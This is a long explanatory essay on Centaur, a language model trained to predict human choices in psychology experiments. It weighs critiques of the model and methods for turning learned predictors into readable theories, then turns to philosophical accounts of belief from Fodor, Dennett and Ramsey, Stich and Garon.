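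Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur's makers did not put it through severe tests, meaning tests that a model would probably fail if the claims about it were false. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers had earlier made a similar complaint about networks that recognise objects in pictures. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) recounts that many researchers inferred that these networks work in a similar way to people because they seem to do about as well, but that Bowers and colleagues found little evidence of this similarity. They say it is unclear whether Centaur reproduces many of the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories.

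### A memory without limits

In their own tests, Bowers and colleagues also found that Centaur recalled far longer strings of digits than people can and gave reaction times that no person could achieve. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times as considerably different from people's.

The result for memory follows from how Centaur works. The whole list of digits stays in its input text, and it can refer back to any part of that text when answering. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point out that the input text has no limit comparable to the three or four items people can hold in working memory, and that nothing in it fades. Any forgetting in Centaur's answers must come from imitating people who forgot.

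Psych-101 includes experiments in which people repeat back lists of digits, and Centaur predicted their answers better than the cognitive model did. Centaur therefore learned to predict human forgetting in those experiments, but apparently did not acquire a memory limit that applies to other tasks. ACT-R, by contrast, uses the same equation for how memories fade in every task.

The impossible reaction times are weaker evidence, because any reaction time Centaur gives is only predicted text. Its makers did not use such figures when they estimated human response times, so the new test does not undermine their result.

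### Taking away the instructions

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur with parts of its input text removed. They found that it could outperform cognitive models with only the person's earlier choices and no description of the task. In other tasks, it did poorly without those choices. Xie and Zhu suggest that Centaur may have learned a shortcut based on patterns in people's responses.

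In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) gave Centaur false instructions on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one of these, participants decide whether to plant trees in either of two gardens, and learn from the results which trees grow well in each. A typical line of the text given to Centaur describes a tree with many leaves and few branches, then states that the person pressed J to reject it and that planting it would have earned 50 points. The false instruction was to always answer J, whatever else the text said.

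| What Centaur could read | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| The trials, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The trials, with the false instruction | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys the person had pressed | 2 of 4 |

Centaur's predictions were worse than with the original text in all three conditions, so it was using some of what the researchers had removed. But Liu and Ding argue that a model which understood the tasks should have done no better than chance without the information needed to perform them, and should have predicted J every time after the false instruction. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate responses.

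This conclusion is too strong for the first two conditions. Someone who had never seen the instructions for the gardening task could work out most of them by reading a few dozen trials. In the false-instruction condition, the text after the instruction showed a person often pressing other keys, so a reader would soon stop believing the instruction. A fairer test would let Centaur make its own choices after the false instruction, with no human choices in the text to contradict that instruction.

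The third condition is more damaging because a list of keys contains nothing about trees or gardens. On two of the tasks, Centaur could beat the cognitive model without any information about what the person was judging, so its better score there is poor evidence that it has a better account of how people make the judgement. Centaur may have scored better partly because it could adjust to each person's habits, while the cognitive models used the same parameters for everybody. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, psychologists usually fit such models to one person's choices and test them on the same person's later choices, so Centaur's scoring method puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage.

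### Masking what people saw

Oh and Gobet replied with a larger experiment, using eight smaller models that they had trained in the same way as Centaur. They removed the text in stages, starting with the instructions. Then they replaced the details of what each person saw and was told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", keeping the layout of each trial and adding a minimal description of the permitted responses. Finally, they deleted everything except that description and the person's choices.

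They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept at each stage:

retention = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full text)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the score for guessing. The table gives the average retention over 27 experiments. The last column converts these figures into scores for an example task with two options, on which a model scores 0.44 with the full text and guessing would score 0.69.

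| What the models could read | Retention | Equivalent NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Details masked too | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Only the choices and permitted responses | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Masking the details accounted for 75.7 per cent of the total loss, removing the instructions for 12.5 per cent, and removing the layout for 11.7 per cent. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither a person's past choices nor the layout of the trials is enough to explain how well the models predict.

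These results are compatible with Liu and Ding's, partly because the two teams removed different things and used different standards. Instructions matter little if the trials reveal the task, and Oh and Gobet's models also did almost as well without them. Liu and Ding tested whether Centaur still beat the cognitive models, while Oh and Gobet measured how much worse it did than with the full text.

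A model can predict better than a simple baseline even if it leaves out much of the information that explains the behaviour. Suppose a diary records only that Ana took the train on three mornings and then the bus on the next three. Someone who doesn't know that the train line is closed can still guess that she will take the bus tomorrow, and will probably do better than a model that gives every commuter a 60 per cent chance of taking the train. The same person would do better still with news about the line, particularly on the morning when it reopens.

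The results also depend on which tasks are used. People's past choices predict their behaviour well in some experiments and very poorly in others. Oh and Gobet found that the two tasks on which Xie and Zhu had predicted behaviour from past choices alone were not typical of the 27. Liu and Ding used the four tasks on which Centaur had the largest advantage to begin with.

The figure of 75.7 per cent probably overstates how much the models rely on the details. A model that had only lost useful information could guess and score 0.69. These models did worse, so the masked text must have misled them into confident mistakes, perhaps because their training included no trials this vague. Liu and Ding acknowledge a similar problem with their own test, where the original text may have helped Centaur simply because it resembled the training data.

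For two experiments, Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carried no information. Shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions here, as it should, because the trials no longer made sense as a sequence. The models therefore seem to do more than apply one fixed rule based on the latest choices, although two experiments are a small sample.

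### Predicting a switch and making one

The tests with missing or altered text scored models on how well they predicted people's choices one at a time. This can overrate a model that would perform poorly if it had to generate choices on its own. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a repetition model, which assumes only that people will probably repeat their last choice.

Suppose Ana takes the train for 50 mornings, the line then closes, and she takes the bus for the next 50. A repetition model that gives a 99 per cent chance to whatever she did the day before will be right on 98 of the 99 mornings after the first. Its NLL is excellent:

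NLL = −(98 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01) / 99 = 0.06

When the model runs on its own from the first morning, it has a 1 per cent chance of switching each day, whether or not any trains are running. If it is taking the train when the line closes, there is a 61 per cent chance that it will go to the closed station on all 50 remaining mornings. This fault barely affects the score, because during scoring Ana's choices corrected the model after its only mistake.

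Namazova and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in Centaur. Their first task resembled Ana's closure. One slot machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the machines swapped without warning after 50 of the 100 trials. In the second task, the horizon task, players make four assigned choices between two machines, then either one or six free choices. People with six choices left are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, because they have time to use what they learn.

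The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changes without warning. People sometimes keep using the old rule, and sometimes abandon the right one.

| Task | Predicting the next choice | Running on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that swap | Better than Llama | Weak response to the swap, and none in some runs |
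| Horizon task | About as good as the cognitive model | No sign of the human effect of having more choices left |
| Card sorting | Worse than the cognitive model | Many more mistakes of both kinds than people make |

Llama predicted choices in the first task less well than Centaur, but it responded to the swap more appropriately when it ran on its own. In some runs, Centaur chose the first machine on every trial, like the repetition model. In others, it moved between the machines more or less at random.

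In that task, the models had to predict the choices of a simple learning program, not people. The program keeps a value V for each machine and updates it after each result r by the rule V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V), which moves the value halfway towards the result. The test therefore shows that Centaur could predict a learner that responds to the swap, even though Centaur did not respond properly itself. It does not measure how far Centaur's behaviour was from that of real players, although earlier studies had found that people change machines several trials after a swap.

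On the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues used data from 31 people, and their result seems to conflict with the one Binz and colleagues reported. Binz and colleagues found that simulated players earned about as many points as people and showed a similar overall tendency to explore. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number left to make. This is the stricter test, because psychologists designed the task to measure that change. Both results may be correct, because a simulated player could explore as much as people do on average without exploring more when it is more useful.

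Centaur was not trained on card sorting, so its failure there is better evidence of how far its abilities transfer than of what it learned from Psych-101. But transfer matters if researchers want to use Centaur to try out new experiments before recruiting people, as its makers propose. Namazova and colleagues don't require a simulated participant to explain anything. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is useful without modelling how proteins fold. Centaur falls short in these tasks because it does not reliably produce human-like behaviour.

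### Could Centaur fit anything?

Orr and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no cognitive mechanism and could probably fit data that no human mind would produce.

Centaur's poor record at guessing an artificial agent's moves is not clear evidence against Orr and colleagues' claim, which is about what the network could learn. Centaur had been trained on data from people, and training it on the agent's moves might well have improved its guesses. It was also simulating a human participant, and people had the same difficulty.

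The task with the machines that swap is a little more informative, because Centaur predicted an artificial learner's choices better than Llama did. This is some evidence that Centaur's training did not limit it to predicting people. But researchers devised that type of learner to describe how people and animals learn, so its choices were not very different from a person's. A better test would train one copy of the network on real memory data and another on data in which memories improve with disuse. If both copies learned equally well, Orr and colleagues would be right that a good fit reveals little about human memory.

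Centaur has about 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in its training data. That ratio exaggerates how freely it could fit those choices, because training adjusted only the adapters, which have about 100 million weights, or roughly ten per choice.

Another objection is that Centaur reads a description of each experiment, whereas the original participants may have seen pictures or had to respond at a certain pace. In the go/no-go task, for example, people press a key for one signal and hold back for another. Doing this in real time may be quite different from reading about it. Orr and colleagues suggest giving people the text versions too, so that psychologists can compare the two directly.

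Orr and colleagues also dispute the claim that Centaur meets most of Newell's criteria. They score the underlying network, which further training can change, separately from the finished Centaur, which has fixed weights.

| Newell's criterion | Underlying network | Finished Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Yes | No |
| Human speed | Not applicable | Unspecified |
| Acting in ways that serve its needs | Not applicable | Unspecified |
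| Vast knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Coping with errors and the unexpected | Yes | Yes, but hard to judge |
| Combining kinds of knowledge | Maybe | Maybe |
| Natural language | Yes | Yes |
| Self-awareness | No | No |
| Learning from the environment | Yes | Not in the usual sense |
| Development | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evolution | Unknown | Unknown |
| Running on a brain | Unknown | No |

The finished Centaur model meets only three of the twelve criteria, and one of those is doubtful. The verdict that it does not learn is debatable, because its predictions change as it reads more of a person's session. Orr and colleagues count this as extra input, since nothing remains once the text is gone. Their objection is fair if Centaur is meant to model skills that people keep, but weaker if the experiment lasts an hour. ACT-R is also weak on several of these criteria, so the clearest difference between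 the two is that ACT-R specifies how long mental steps take.

### Matching Centaur without its training

Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether a model needs Centaur's training to predict people as well as Centaur does. They gave five general language models without this training information about how the two-step task pays out, based on 150 simulations. The models then predicted 300 human decisions. Their scores were close to Centaur's, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also found that models without the training could be highly similar to brain scans.

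They use these results to warn against the ascription fallacy, their term for concluding from a system's human-like performance that it works as people do. If several quite different systems perform equally well, we can't tell from their performance which of them, if any, has the human mechanism.

The warning is sound, but the scores support it only weakly. Da Pelo and colleagues could not read probabilities directly from every model, so they collected 150 answers from each one for every decision and counted how many matched the person's choice. They used a setting meant to make a model give its most likely answer every time. The answers still varied, but much of that variation may have come from small differences in how the computers ran the model, and need not reflect the probability the model assigned to each choice. The researchers say the comparison with Centaur is descriptive, not like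 for like.

Da Pelo and colleagues also graded Centaur on whether it contains the parts that a standard theory of the two-step task requires. Centaur got one-sixth of the marks, for keeping information available between the first choice and the reward. It got none for the other requirements: updating its values after each reward, explicitly calculating the consequences of a choice, and having a limited memory. However, the grade depends on the theory's assumption that people mix model-free and model-based learning, which Feher da Silva and Hare have disputed. Da Pelo and colleagues also inferred from the network's general design, not from experiments on what happens inside it, that the explicit calculation was missing.

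### Would explicit models pass?

It would be unfair to reject Centaur for failing tests that its rivals would also fail. ACT-R should do well on tests of memory and reaction time, because its memories fade and its rules take time to fire. But a BDI agent would do no better than Centaur, since a program like Ana's could store a thousand digits as beliefs and recall them all a year later.

The tests with missing or false instructions hardly apply to most explicit models, because a psychologist reads the instructions and writes the rules, and the program never receives the original text. Replacing the instructions afterwards with an order always to answer J would leave the program's predictions unchanged. By Liu and Ding's standard, it would understand the task even less than Centaur does. Masking what people saw would still be a valid test, since a model that judges trees by their leaves can't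 do so without information about the leaves.

Small models of learning do better when they run on their own. A model that updates its estimate of a machine's value after each result will switch once the machines swap payoffs, and a model built for card sorting behaved more like people than Centaur did. A basic BDI agent would never switch, because it doesn't learn from experience. Its programmer could add a plan such as "after three losses, try the other machine", but would then have supplied the behaviour the model was supposed to explain.

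Explicit models perform worst when the task changes. For example, the cognitive model did little better than guessing on the game with a third option. Critics can also object that explicit models could fit anything, since an ACT-R modeller can write new rules for each task.

The table compares the main types of model on the five senses of "explains". "One-task models" are small cognitive models such as the one that learns the value of each slot machine.

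| Type of model | Predicts the next act | Reproduces whole patterns | Says what a different belief or goal would change | Describes the mechanism | Gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agents | Seldom tested on individuals | Plausible crowds, but few comparisons with people | Yes for the program, largely untested for people | Proposes one, with little human evidence | Yes, and they are true of the program |
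| ACT-R and Soar | In tasks that someone has modelled | Some, including children's typical mistakes | Yes, if the modeller has included the belief or goal | Proposes one that evidence can count against | Partly, from the goals and rules it used |
| Rational-agent models | Often, but not habitual slips | Some, if they allow for noise and the effort of thinking | Yes, this is their main strength | Usually not | Yes, but they may not be the real causes |
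| One-task models | Fairly well, but often poorly if the task changes | Often, including some that Centaur misses | Only for quantities in their equations | Proposes a simple one | Rarely |
| Centaur and similar models | Best in most experiments tested | Some, with clear failures | Uncertain, and they may miss changes in the task | Does not propose one | Not from their predictions alone |

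## Turning learned predictors into theories people can read

Researchers can use Centaur's predictions to find faults in theories that propose a mechanism, even though Centaur proposes none itself. If a learned model predicts Ana's commute on wet Mondays much better than an explicit model does, a researcher can look at those mornings, work out what the explicit model might be missing, revise it and compare the two again.

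*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) sets out this method. "Regret" means error that a modeller could have avoided, so it excludes error caused by randomness in people's choices.

### Separating mistakes from noise

Comparing the theory directly with what people did can be misleading, though it may seem simpler. Suppose that Ana has a 70 per cent chance of taking the bus when it rains, and the theory predicts 50 per cent. If she happens to take the train one wet morning, the theory seems to have overestimated her chance of taking the bus, when in fact it underestimated it. A network trained on thousands of wet mornings might predict 68 per cent, which would show the researcher that the theory's estimate is too low.

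Agrawal and colleagues express this as an equation. Let f be the true value, g the theory's prediction, y what the researcher observes and σ² the variance of the noise:

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The largest gaps between theory and data therefore often come from noise, particularly in a big dataset, which contains more flukes. Comparing the theory with a network's prediction h replaces σ² with a term that depends on the network's own errors:

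average of (h − g)² = average of [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(h − f) + (h − f)²]

The network is the better guide once the last two terms add up to less than σ². With enough training data, they will.

The researchers tried this on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory was a rational-agent model that adds up the value of the people and animals on each side, with penalties for swerving and for pedestrians crossing illegally.

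The theory's prediction was furthest from the data in a dilemma about whether to kill four people or one dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who faced it, 99 per cent chose to kill the humans, whereas the theory had predicted 12 per cent and the network 17 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11 and 26 per cent, so the result was probably a fluke, and revising the theory to fit it would have made the theory worse.

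The dilemmas where the theory and the network differed most were more useful. In these, the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. Most people chose to swerve. The theory often predicted the opposite, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals in all circumstances. After four rounds of such changes, the theory's accuracy in predicting decisions rose from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's.

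The revisions kept the idea that people choose the side they value more, but a side's value no longer depended only on adding up who was on it. The theory also became harder to understand. By the last round, it had special terms for combinations of three circumstances, such as a car heading towards humans who are crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals.

Searching old data can turn up chance patterns, so the researchers registered predictions for three of their findings and then tested them on about 2,000 new people. One finding was that people do not fully apply the rule of saving humans over animals to criminals. In the new experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other people over dogs. Another finding was that people hold children less responsible for crossing illegally, unless an adult is with them. Three of the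 four differences predicted for this finding were statistically significant.

### Choosing products from expert ratings

Agrawal and colleagues needed millions of decisions to train their network. The work on Centaur showed that researchers could apply the method to a small experiment by using an existing model instead of training their own.

Participants in that experiment had to pick the better of two invented products. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew that the experts were 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent reliable. The original study considered three strategies. A person might count the approvals, add them up with more weight for more reliable experts, or follow the most reliable expert who favoured one product over the other. Psychologists call the last strategy take-the-best.

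Centaur's developers asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain each participant's choices. One explanation was that the participant counted approvals and turned to the best expert only to break a tie. The developers wrote this as a formula, which fitted people's choices better than any of the three original strategies.

They measured fit by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a model's errors with a penalty for each number the modeller adjusts to fit the data:

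AIC = 2k + 2 × n × NLL

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of choices. A lower AIC is better. For a person who makes 96 choices, a model with two parameters and an NLL of 0.10 scores 4 + 19.2 = 23.2. A third parameter adds 2 points, so it improves the score only if it lowers the NLL by more than about 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the penalty hardly matters in very large datasets. Their network had a better AIC than their starting theory, even though the network had over 3,000 parameters and the theory had 22.

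Across all the participants analysed, the tie-break strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur had the greatest advantage. In each, the person had picked the product with fewer approvals because a better expert favoured it. For example, someone chose product A, which the first and fourth experts had approved, over product B, which the second, third and fourth had approved. The tie-break strategy picks B because it has three approvals to A's two.

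The researchers therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average. The formula in the preprint *Centaur* gives a product the value

σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

where σ lies between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. An approval adds 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 to the take-the-best score, depending on the expert. Product A scores 1.125 and has two approvals, while B scores 0.875 and has three. With σ at 0.5, B is worth more (1.94 against 1.56). With σ at 0.9, A is worth more (1.21 against 1.09). This model had an AIC of 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

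The match is less conclusive than it looks. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants and the researchers analysed only the tenth held out of Centaur's training, so the result depends on ten people at most. They also fitted σ and the noise level to each person's choices, but did not fit Centaur to those choices. AIC is meant to correct for this extra fitting, but it does not account for the formulas that researchers try and reject.

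Centaur's makers conclude that people combine heuristics (rules of thumb) rather than weighing all the ratings. Their formula does not establish this, because averaging the two heuristics is the same as giving each expert a fixed weight and adding the approvals. The table shows these weights, scaled so that the best expert's is 1. The last row gives the weights that would be ideal if the experts made mistakes independently. These are proportional to ln(reliability / (1 − reliability)).

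| Strategy | 90% expert | 80% expert | 70% expert | 60% expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count approvals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original weighted sum | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Take-the-best | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Mix with σ = 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Ideal | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

A participant with σ near 0.85 would behave much like a rational agent who wants the better product and has accurate beliefs about the experts. So the same formula describes both someone who mixes two shortcuts and someone who weighs all the evidence sensibly. Choices alone can't distinguish the two, although response times or eye movements might.

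### Gambles and board games

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, built a readable theory into the network from the start. They collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 different problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They then trained a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions on how a gamble gets its value.

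The most restricted network follows expected utility theory. It multiplies the probability of each payoff by how much the person values that payoff, then adds up the results. It learns only the curve that turns money into value. In prospect theory, people also distort the probabilities, so a network that follows this theory learns a second curve for the distortion. An unrestricted network can use any information about the two gambles in any way.

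| Model | What it assumes | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | People value money subjectively | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | They also distort probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | They do both, in ways that depend on the two gambles | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Nothing about how people value gambles | 84.8% |

Much of the improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other, which conflicts with a basic assumption of many rational-agent models. In Ana's case, the value she places on a 35-minute bus ride would depend on whether the alternative is a train or a taxi.

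The researchers found the problems on which the unrestricted network most outperformed the classic theories, and used them to design the mixture of theories model. It has two value curves and two probability curves, which closely resemble those in expected utility theory and prospect theory, and it blends them differently for each problem. The model therefore keeps the rational-agent idea that people weigh payoffs by their likelihood, but drops the assumption that they do so the same way every time.

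A reader can easily understand the four curves but not how they are blended, because two more neural networks control the blending. Peterson and colleagues could report only which features, such as the largest and smallest payoffs, best predict the blend.

The model also assigns a fixed probability to choosing a gamble when all of its outcomes are worse than all of the other gamble's. People in this dataset chose such gambles more often than one would expect, perhaps because online participants answer more randomly, so this part of the model may reflect inattention rather than an attitude to risk.

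A theory that fits average behaviour may fit few individuals. *To each their own theory* compares more than 20 theories of risky choice on 300 people and finds that almost every theory is the best explanation of somebody's choices. A mixture of the theories explained people's choices best overall.

*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) applied the method to four-in-a-row, starting with the planning model described earlier. The data were 82.8 million moves that 1.2 million people made on their phones. Most positions after the opening occurred only once, so the researchers could not simply count what people did in each.

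The best network had an NLL of 1.87 per move, against 2.17 for the planning model, and its top guess was right 42 per cent of the time against 35 per cent. The positions where the two differed most suggested three changes:

- **Corners.** People often open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. Adding this preference improved the predictions slightly.
- **Defence.** The planning model often failed to block an opponent who was about to win, while people usually did block. The model gave attacking moves such high scores that it dropped the defensive ones before looking ahead. Giving weight to immediate threats fixed this.
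- **Impossible rows.** People sometimes seemed to build or block rows that had no room for a fourth piece. Adding this to the model did not improve its predictions any further.

The change to defence helped most, and it made the simulated player more sensible. The planning model had been making a mistake that people do not make, because of how its scoring and search worked together. The researchers had not known about it, although they had already tested the model extensively.

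Even so, the best revised model closed only about 0.03 of the 0.30 gap in NLL. The network evidently detects many more patterns in people's play that nobody has yet described.

In matrix games, two players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoff for each combination of choices. Each player has to guess what the other will do, and perhaps what the other expects them to do. Oh and Gobet recount that Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied 90,000 decisions in 2,400 such games and found that people think more strategically in some games than in others. Theories that give a person one fixed level of sophistication could not account for this. A rational-agent model can still describe these players as pursuing goals and forming beliefs about each other, but it has to let the depth of their reasoning vary from game to game.

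### Letting a program write the theory

In all these studies, a person had to examine the errors and think of an explanation. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, gave that job to the language model Qwen3. They returned to the product experiment and started with the three original strategies, written as short computer programs. In each round, they sent Qwen3 the current program and the choices that Centaur had predicted noticeably better than the program had, and asked for an improved program.

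They ran this process 30 times, with five rounds each. The final programs had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best scored 71.7, the same as the hand-made mix. Many of the programs gave extra weight to the best expert, which is much the same idea the researchers had. But picking the best of 30 results makes a lucky fit more likely, and AIC doesn't correct for that either. Testing the winning program on new participants would be a better check.

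Automation also removes the safeguard of having a person choose each new feature. Agrawal and colleagues wanted that safeguard because networks can learn accidental patterns in the data. They cite networks that read medical scans using clues about which hospital a scan came from. If Centaur predicted some choices only from a person's habit of repeating key presses, a program written to match its predictions might include that habit as if it were a way of judging products.

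In GeCCo, which Rmus and colleagues introduced in 2025, a general language model writes cognitive models as code, without using a learned model of behaviour as a reference. Oh and Gobet report that these models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best hand-made models.

A good score can be wrong, however, if the program calculates it itself. A faulty program could give Ana a 60 per cent chance of taking the bus but calculate its score using 90 per cent. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) presents a newer system, DisCo, and compares it with GeCCo on tasks involving planning, learning and memory. Both systems started from a standard model of each task and wrote 200 candidates in each of five runs. In GeCCo, the language model writes the scoring code, so the researchers checked that each program's score matched its stated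 probabilities and left invalid models out of the comparison.

Other researchers use program search, in which a language model writes many variations on a program and the computer keeps those that predict best. Castro and colleagues (2025) have used it to look for models of animal as well as human behaviour.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar take another approach. They train recurrent networks, which carry information from one choice to the next, but use only a handful of units. When a network stores everything it has learned about two slot machines in one or two numbers, researchers can plot how each win or loss changes those numbers and compare the result with known learning rules. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, recurrent networks are harder to train and analyse than the kind they used, but suit the simple tasks and small datasets common in psychology.

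### What kind of theory comes out

The revised theories are readable to varying degrees, but none is a full belief-goal-plan model. The theories of moral choice and gambling are rational-agent models with extra rules or changeable values. The product formula can be read as a mix of heuristics or as a rational weighing of evidence. Recurrent networks trained on slot machines tend to yield learning rules. The four-in-a-row model comes closest, since its player has a goal, knows the position and works out what might happen, but the player starts afresh at each move and never commits to a plan.

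That does not show that people lack intentions, because the method was unlikely to detect them. The moral dilemmas and gambles were separate problems, so there was little chance for a plan to carry over from one to the next. In four-in-a-row, Kuperwajs and colleagues deliberately gave the network only the current board, to match the planning model. If a player had decided three moves earlier to build along the bottom row, neither model could have used that decision unless it showed in the position. A network that also received the earlier moves might predict better. Researchers could then examine the improvement for signs of lasting plans, though some of it would probably reflect each player's style.

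The result also depends on the theory that researchers start with. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the rational choice model they assumed throughout may have the wrong form. A researcher could also start with a BDI model of Ana. If that model predicted that she would stop taking the bus as soon as the line reopened, but a learned model predicted that she would keep taking it for two days, the researcher might add a rule for when she reconsiders. The revised model would then contain an intention. But a habit could explain the same two days, so the researcher would still need a test to tell the two apart, such as changing what Ana wants.

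If the only aim had been to predict the product choices, the work could have stopped at Centaur's 72.5. Even Lehmen and colleagues, who use Centaur for its predictions, see it as a way towards better explanatory models.

A short formula takes less compute to run and is easier to check, which a defender of prediction could call mere convenience. But the formula for the product choices also rules out some choices, which Centaur has not been shown to do. As long as a person's choices favour higher-valued products at all, the formula cannot predict that they will prefer a product every expert rejected to one every expert approved, so an experiment that found this preference could prove the formula wrong.

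This partly answers Orr and colleagues' complaint about models that could fit anything, but it gives little support for models with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The psychologists' theories had missed patterns that a network found, and the changes made to fix them were often rules of thumb or special cases. These changes make human choices easier to describe, but they don't show that people store beliefs, desires and intentions as a BDI agent does.

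## Looking for beliefs, goals and plans inside learned systems

Nobody wrote beliefs or goals into the networks that exposed gaps in psychologists' theories, but the networks may have acquired some. For example, storing something like Ana's belief that the line is closed would help a network predict where she goes. Whether this would count as a belief depends on what beliefs are, and philosophers disagreed about that long before language models existed.

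### Stored sentences or useful patterns

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs depend on sentence-like items in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives a version in which a person believes something if and only if they stand in a particular psychological relation to a mental representation with that meaning. Desire is a different relation. If Ana believes that the line is closed, her mind contains a symbol with that meaning, and the symbol plays the role of a belief. If she wanted the line to be closed, a symbol with the same meaning would play the role of a desire.

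A BDI program fits this description almost exactly, because `line(closed)` is a symbol and the program treats it differently depending on whether it is stored as a belief or a goal. A trained network would have beliefs in Fodor's sense only if it had developed something similar.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, sets a weaker requirement for beliefs to be real. He compares them to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by cutting an object open but which help predict how it will move. Beliefs, on his account, are patterns in what someone does, and a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones and a few dots are the wrong colour. One can describe it dot by dot, or give the rule and list the exceptions. The second description is shorter unless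 there are too many exceptions.

The same test works for Ana. Recording whether she took the train or the bus on each of 250 mornings takes 250 bits. Suppose she took the bus on 12 of them. Identifying one morning out of 250 takes about 8 bits, so "always the train" plus 12 exceptions takes about 96 bits. If she had heard about a closure on ten of those 12 mornings, someone who knows what news she heard can use the rule "the train, unless she believes the line is closed". That leaves two exceptions, which take about 16 bits. Attributing the belief to Ana therefore shortens the description, whatever is going on in her head.

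Dennett also imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The computer would need around ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move by repeatedly applying the rule to every cell, or by working out which move is best. The second method is far quicker, but it fails if the computer plays badly.

Dennett argues that such patterns are causal because they support predictions about what would happen under different conditions, so he rejects the criticism that they are only convenient fictions. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what passers-by take the sign to mean than from its lettering. But he accepts that two observers may attribute somewhat different beliefs to the same person, with nothing to settle which observer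 is right. Ana's colleague wants to know whether she took the bus because of the closure or because of her friend. Dennett's view is less helpful here than Fodor's, which at least implies that there is something in her head to find.

### A network with no place for a single belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, people have no beliefs. In folk psychology, they say, beliefs are separate states with meanings, and each can help cause one action while playing no part in another. They call this propositional modularity. For example, we accept that someone could forget only where the car keys are, and that a woman who had two reasons for going to her office may have acted on only one of them.

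A network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit learned to judge 16 sentences as true or false, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

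Everything the network had learned was in 68 connection weights and five other adjustable numbers, called biases. Each answer depended on many of these numbers, and each number affected many answers. No part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur, so it made no sense to ask whether that belief had contributed to some other answer. The researchers then trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, "fish have eggs". The two networks' weights and biases differed throughout, whereas the same addition to a BDI program would have meant adding one item to a list.

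That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the second network was trained separately. Two networks trained on the same 16 sentences from different random starting weights would probably also differ throughout. A better test would be trying to change one answer in the first network without disturbing the others.

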